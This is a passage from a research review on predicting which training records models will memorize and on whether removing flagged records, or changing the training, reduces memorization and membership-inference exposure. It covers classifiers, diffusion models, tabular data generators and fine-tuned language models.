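Cumulative loss gives a usable ranking sooner, but the bound no longer helps. Losses cannot be negative, so the final sum is at least as large as the sum at epoch 20. A record with a high sum at epoch 20 will therefore finish with a high sum, but this does not prove that the model memorized it. A low sum will probably stay low, although the record's loss may rise again.

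A related problem is that Kozal and colleagues' measure cannot rank the records that the model has not yet learned at epoch 20, which are the ones most likely to be at risk. For these records, the developer knows only that the learning event will come later. The measure could at most help the developer set aside the records that the model learned early.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* is more useful for forecasting. It adds up how much the loss changes in response to small changes in each image, and finds that models learn the images they memorize less earlier in training. It also proposes a stopping point, when the overall size of the model's parameters peaks. Among the forecasts for classifiers, the one by Dentan and colleagues was tested most directly on a paused run. It identified about two thirds of the vulnerable records in one-epoch runs.

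A record can also have a high early loss for reasons that have little to do with the record itself. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) study a collection of bird photographs in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. The model learns the background first. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected early loss is above 0.69, the loss from random guessing, for birds on the unusual background and below it for the rest, no matter how easy the bird is to recognize. An early ranking could therefore flag every land bird photographed near water, including many that the model would later learn to classify without memorizing.

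### Estimating vulnerability from one trained model

A developer can also estimate a record's vulnerability from a single trained model, without a loss trace. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from linear regression, where a formula gives the effect of removing a record. They approximate the resulting rise in the record's loss as

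$$\widehat{\Delta\ell}(x) = \frac{2e^2h}{1-h}$$

The residual $e$ is the model's error on the record. The leverage $h$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the record pulls the model's prediction towards itself, which depends on how unusual the record's features are. With a residual of 0.5, a record scores 0.125 if its leverage is 0.2 and 0.005 if its leverage is 0.01. A record gets a high score only if its features are unusual and the model fits it poorly.

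For neural networks, the paper applies the corresponding formula to the last layer only. It tests how many of the 1% of records most vulnerable to LiRA are in the top 5% of each ranking. A random list of the same size would contain 5% of them. The right half of the table uses models that had not trained on the images in question.

| Dataset | Loss, trained on the images | Score, trained on the images | Loss, not trained on them | Score, not trained on them |
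|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24% | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 74% | 90% | 86% | 96% |

The score beats the loss in every row, but on the two CIFAR datasets the difference between the left and right halves is larger. Training on an image reduces the error that made it stand out. This suggests a way to screen data in advance, by training on part of the dataset and scoring the rest before using it.

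For CIFAR-10, scoring one model took 30 seconds, compared with 13 hours to train the 200 shadow models for LiRA. But with a text classifier in which only the last layer was trained, the method found fewer than 10% of the most vulnerable records, slightly fewer than the loss did. It also did worse than the loss on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where some models reached 99% accuracy on their training data. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that leverage added little there because it ranked the images in almost the same order as the loss did.

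They used finished models throughout, and the formula assumes that training has converged. Applying it to an early checkpoint would break that assumption.

### Two records, two kinds of risk

The conflict over whether at-risk records are learned first or last largely disappears when the two kinds of memorization are separated. The table illustrates this with two text records, A and B. Its probabilities are per-token geometric means over a 32-token continuation.

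| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the model trained on the record | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Probability if it did not | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss per token if it trained on the record | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Loss per token if it did not | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Counterfactual memorization (difference in probability) | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Chance of sampling all 32 tokens after training | 72% | 1 in 13 million |

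Record A is reproducible but has low counterfactual memorization. It might be a licence notice that the model could nearly reproduce from other copies. Record B has high counterfactual memorization because training on it made a large difference, but the model is very unlikely to output it in full. Choosing the most probable token each time would also fail to reproduce B if another token were more probable at any position, which is likely when the average token probability is only 0.60.

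Early in training, a record has had little influence on the model, so its loss depends mainly on what the model has learned from other records. The early loss is therefore a rough guide to the probability without training on the record, shown in the second row of the table. Ranking low losses first will find A and ranking high losses first will find B, so the correct ranking depends on which kind of record is the target.

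B is also more exposed to membership inference, but the difference is less decisive. On the scale LiRA uses, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, training moves A by 1.65 and B by 3.35. If A's value varied half as much as B's from one model to the next, the two would be about equally easy to detect.

Counterfactual memorization also depends on how performance is measured. If performance means the chance of producing the whole continuation, training raises A's from 19% to 72% while B's stays close to zero, so A has the higher counterfactual memorization. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies of text and studies of classifiers, because a language model has to get every token right and a classifier only one label.

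The example also explains the two groups of outliers. Suppose two images each have a probability of 0.05 when left out of training, and training on them raises one to 0.98 and the other to 0.10. Their early losses are the same, but their counterfactual memorization is 0.93 and 0.05. High early loss is therefore a good warning only when the model eventually fits nearly every record. Pollock and colleagues' classifiers did, with over 99% accuracy on their training data, but a single pass over web text leaves many hard records unlearned. Zhang and colleagues found such texts at the bottom of their ranking by counterfactual memorization.

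This account does not explain the most dangerous records. A private phone number that a model learns to recite has a low probability if the model doesn't train on it and a high one if it does, so it is both reproducible and counterfactually memorized. Early on, its loss looks like that of B or of a number that the model never learns. This happens in practice, since the model memorized Borkar and colleagues' slower-drop sequences despite their weak response to the first training step. Repetition seems to account for many of these cases, but we cannot tell from the early loss which hard records the model will later fit.

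It is also unclear whether diffusion models learn the records at risk first or last. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that memorized images have an unusually small loss compared with the average at the same noise level. But the model has already memorized those images, and a classifier would also be expected to have a low loss at that stage. Merger and Goldt found that the most copied images tend to be isolated ones, which a model would probably predict poorly without training on them. These images could therefore have a high loss early in training even though their final loss is low. Sule and colleagues define a counterfactual measure that could help settle this, based on how much more likely a diffusion model is to generate an image if it trained on that image. However, their removal test was too narrow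 to show whether high or low early loss is the better warning sign.

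## Does acting on an early warning reduce memorization?

A developer who trusts a forecast can remove the flagged records and train again, which also tests the forecast. If the right records were flagged, removing them should reduce memorization more than removing the same number at random. The random comparison matters because training on less data can itself change how much a model memorizes.

### Removing the most copied rows

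Fang and colleagues made this comparison on Adult, the census table. They ranked the rows by how often a fully trained TabDDPM model copied them, removed the top-ranked rows, and trained a new model. With no rows removed, the memorization ratio (the share of generated rows that copy a training row) was 31.33%.

| Share of rows removed | Ratio after removing the most copied rows | Ratio after removing random rows |
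|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.12% | 31.82% |
| 10% | 19.35% | 26.35% |
| 20% | 19.86% | 27.63% |

Removing the top 10% cut the ratio by 38.24%, while removing a random 10% cut it by 15.90%. Targeted removal also reduced it more at the other two sizes, by 5.7 and 7.8 percentage points. These results support the claim that a few rows account for much of the copying.

The random column is odd, though. Removing 5% of the rows raised the ratio slightly, removing 10% lowered it by five points, and removing 20% lowered it by less. Diffusion models usually copy more when they have less training data, so random removal should not have lowered the ratio. Fang and colleagues give no spread for these figures, and some of them may be off by several points by chance.

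Because this ranking also needs the finished model, it is not a forecast. For a developer partway through a run, Fang and colleagues propose DynamicCut, which ranks rows by their highest early Mem-AUC values, removes the top 10%, and retrains on the rest. The next table shows its results for TabDDPM, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Ratio without removal | Ratio with DynamicCut | Relative reduction |
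|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.33 ± 0.45% | 18.69 ± 1.04% | 3% |
| Shoppers | 31.37 ± 0.31% | 29.41 ± 2.38% | 6% |
| Adult | 31.01 ± 0.18% | 26.80 ± 1.03% | 14% |

If the ± values are standard deviations, only the reduction on Adult is clearly larger than chance would produce. But the DynamicCut experiment didn't include a comparison with random removal, and in the earlier experiment on Adult, removing a random 10% of rows lowered the ratio to 26.35%, slightly lower than DynamicCut did. Fang and colleagues have therefore not shown that acting on their early ranking works better than deleting rows at random.

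DynamicCut may have achieved so much less than removal in hindsight because its early ranking probably misses most of the rows that matter. The ranking's ROC-AUC on Adult suggests that it catches about a third of the most copied rows, and DynamicCut achieved about a third of the reduction that hindsight removal did. This may be a coincidence, since a random list would catch only a tenth of those rows and still cut the ratio by 15.90%. The hindsight result could also be a lucky run. Running early, hindsight and random removal side by side, several times each, would show which explanation is right.

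DynamicCut somewhat reduced the quality of the generated data. On Adult, classifiers trained on the generated rows did almost as well as they did without DynamicCut. But a measure of how much of the real data's variety the rows cover fell from 51.5% to 45.5%, and a score for how hard the generated rows are to tell from real ones fell from 94.6% to 86.8%.

### Pruning combined with augmentation

Fang and colleagues got larger reductions by combining DynamicCut with TabCutMix, which creates extra rows by swapping some values between two rows of the same class. On Shoppers, TabCutMix alone lowered TabDDPM's memorization ratio to 25.56%, and adding DynamicCut lowered it to 24.24%, so the pruning contributed little.

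The result also depended heavily on how much they pruned. When they removed 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the rows, the ratio on Shoppers was between 28.43% and 29.46%, worse than with TabCutMix alone. Fang and colleagues suggest that 10% balances removing too little against filtering imprecisely. But removing the top 20% also removes the top 10%, and the result for 10% had a spread of 2.83 points, so chance may have played a part. On Adult, removing 20% worked about as well as removing 10%.

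The study also tested whether a ranking from TabDDPM helps with other generators, CTGAN and TVAE. CTGAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate rows and one to detect fakes, and TVAE is a variational autoencoder for tables. Every pruning run in this test also used TabCutMix.

| Dataset and generator | No treatment | TabCutMix only | Pruned by the generator's own ranking | Pruned by TabDDPM's ranking |
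|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, CTGAN | 21.68% | 19.80% | 16.53% | 19.71% |
| Adult, TVAE | 30.78% | 29.39% | 26.11% | 28.68% |
| Shoppers, CTGAN | 19.80% | 19.06% | 18.71% | 18.58% |
| Shoppers, TVAE | 23.17% | 20.81% | 20.30% | 19.54% |
| Default, CTGAN | 12.83% | 12.87% | 12.47% | 12.69% |
| Default, TVAE | 17.22% | 16.42% | 16.32% | 16.54% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the ranking transfers, because the ratio was lower than with no treatment in all six cases. Pruning by TabDDPM's ranking ranged from 0.1 points worse to 1.3 points better than TabCutMix alone, which is the fairer comparison. On Adult, each generator's own ranking worked much better, which suggests that different generators copy different rows.

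### Removing text before fine-tuning

Borkar and colleagues included a proper random control in their removal test. They ranked the fine-tuning data with their classifier, removed the top-ranked examples, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest. The table shows the share of sequences the model memorized.

| Dataset | Full data | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed | Random 10% removed |
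|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.87% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% | 4.54% |
| The Stack (code) | 3.72% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% | 3.65% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.85% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.072% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% | 0.067% |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.039% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.040% |

Removing the top-ranked 10% of sequences halved memorization on The Stack and cut it by 40% on WildChat. On FineWeb, removing 1% of the data left nothing that the model could reproduce. Random removal changed the memorization rate by 7% at most, so the ranking must have identified many of the sequences that the model would otherwise have memorized. Most of these figures come from a single fine-tuning run, but the results on The Stack barely changed across three random seeds.

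The model lost little quality. With the top 10% removed, its perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points, sometimes upwards, which is little more than the uncertainty in the scores. The benchmarks do not test whether a model fine-tuned on The Stack writes worse code.

The memorization rates appear to cover only the sequences that stayed in the data. A model might still reproduce a removed sequence if it learned the text from a near-copy elsewhere in the data, so a developer who removes a sensitive record should also test whether the new model reproduces it.

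### Changing the training instead of the data

Slack and Al Moubayed respond to partial recitation by changing the training rather than the data. One of their methods stops fine-tuning when the average n-gram score over the training set passes 20%, a threshold they chose by trying several.

The other method adds a penalty to the loss when the model becomes much more confident in a short phrase than it was before fine-tuning:

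$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \lambda \sum_{g} \left[\max\left\{0,\; p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\right\}\right]^2$$

Here $p_\theta(g)$ is the probability that the current model gives to phrase $g$, and $p_{\theta_0}(g)$ is the original model's probability. The margin $\tau$ allows some increase without a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and the original model gives a phrase a probability of 0.1. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.25, there is no penalty. If it rises to 0.6, the excess is 0.3 and the phrase adds $0.09\lambda$ to the loss. The original model has to run alongside the current one throughout training, which takes extra computation.

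Slack and Al Moubayed compared both methods with goldfish loss, an existing technique that leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss so that the model never trains on a complete passage. The table shows their results averaged over six models.

| Method | Sequences memorized | Shortfall from the best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 18.4% | none |
| Stopping at the n-gram threshold | 8.3% | 7.8% |
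| n-gram penalty | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |

The penalty reportedly reduces memorization by up to 40% compared with early stopping. Average memorization was 34% lower with the penalty than with early stopping, and 70% lower than with no mitigation. Goldfish loss, which uses no warning signal, did nearly as well, and did slightly better on Mistral 7B.

These results provide little evidence about whether the n-gram score identifies the right records. The stopping rule uses an average over the whole dataset, and stopping earlier for almost any reason would reduce memorization. Slack and Al Moubayed compared the rule with stopping at the best validation perplexity and at the best task performance, but do not report a comparison with training for fewer epochs. The penalty applies to any phrase that crosses the margin, whether or not the sequence had a high score beforehand.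 A direct test would compare applying the penalty only to high-scoring sequences with applying it to the same number of random ones.

### Removing some records can expose others

Acting on even a perfect forecast may reduce memorization less than hoped. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that when they removed the images most exposed to membership inference, other images became exposed in their place.

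One study used LiRA to measure how easily an attacker could detect each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With a threshold that wrongly flags one in 10,000 images outside the training data, the attack detected 1.5% of the training images. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the count, without retraining, lowered this to 0.1%, which is the rate expected after retraining without them if their removal had no effect on the other images. When the researchers did retrain without those images, the attack detected 0.6% of the rest, six times the expected rate.

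A poor ranking cannot explain this result. Carlini and colleagues scored the images using 200,000 models. When they split the models into two halves and ranked the images with each half, the two top-5,000 lists shared 4,974 images. The smaller dataset wasn't the cause either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.

They also tested whether removing hard images frees up capacity that the model then uses to memorize others. They replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another dataset, which should have taken up that capacity. The remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed just as exposed.

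For ten of the images whose exposure rose most, removing all 5,000 images raised the attack's success rate from 71% to 90% on average. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase. An unusual image seems less exposed when the data also contains a few similar images that are even more unusual.

None of the removal experiments on early or advance forecasts directly measured whether the model memorizes the remaining records more after retraining. That would require comparing the same retained records before and after. Fang and colleagues report only the overall share of copies, which fell by 38% on the Adult dataset when they removed the top 10% of rows. If those rows had accounted for, say, 60% of the copies, removing them should have cut the overall share by at least half, so a 38% cut would mean that the model copied other rows more.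 But they give no number for how many of the copies came from those rows.

Borkar and colleagues' results partly show whether removing highly ranked sequences causes others to be memorized instead. On FineWeb and PG-19, the model memorized nothing after they removed the top 5%, so this did not happen. The results on The Stack are less clear. In one sample, the top 10% of the ranking contained 86% of the memorized sequences, but removing the top 10% from another sample reduced the number of memorized sequences by only about 55%. Other sequences may have become memorized, or the ranking may have worked less well on the second sample, where memorization was nearly twice as common.

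On WildChat, removing the top 10% of the ranking reduced memorization more than the ranking's recall would suggest. That 10% contained 37% of the memorized sequences in the separate sample, but removing it reduced the number of memorized sequences by about 46%. Much of the memorization in WildChat seems to come from repeated text, so removing some copies may have made the model less likely to memorize the others.

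Related records can either protect or expose one another. In experiments with email addresses, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that removing some people's addresses and retraining could make the model reveal other people's. Adding personal information could also increase extraction of other personal information by as much as 7.5 times.

A developer who removes flagged records needs to test the new model, because the earlier forecast applied to the full dataset. Removing records in repeated rounds may not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues removed 100 images at a time, recalculating the ranking after each of 50 rounds, and the remaining images were about as exposed as when they removed all 5,000 at once. They doubt that removing records can replace differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single record but usually makes the model less accurate.
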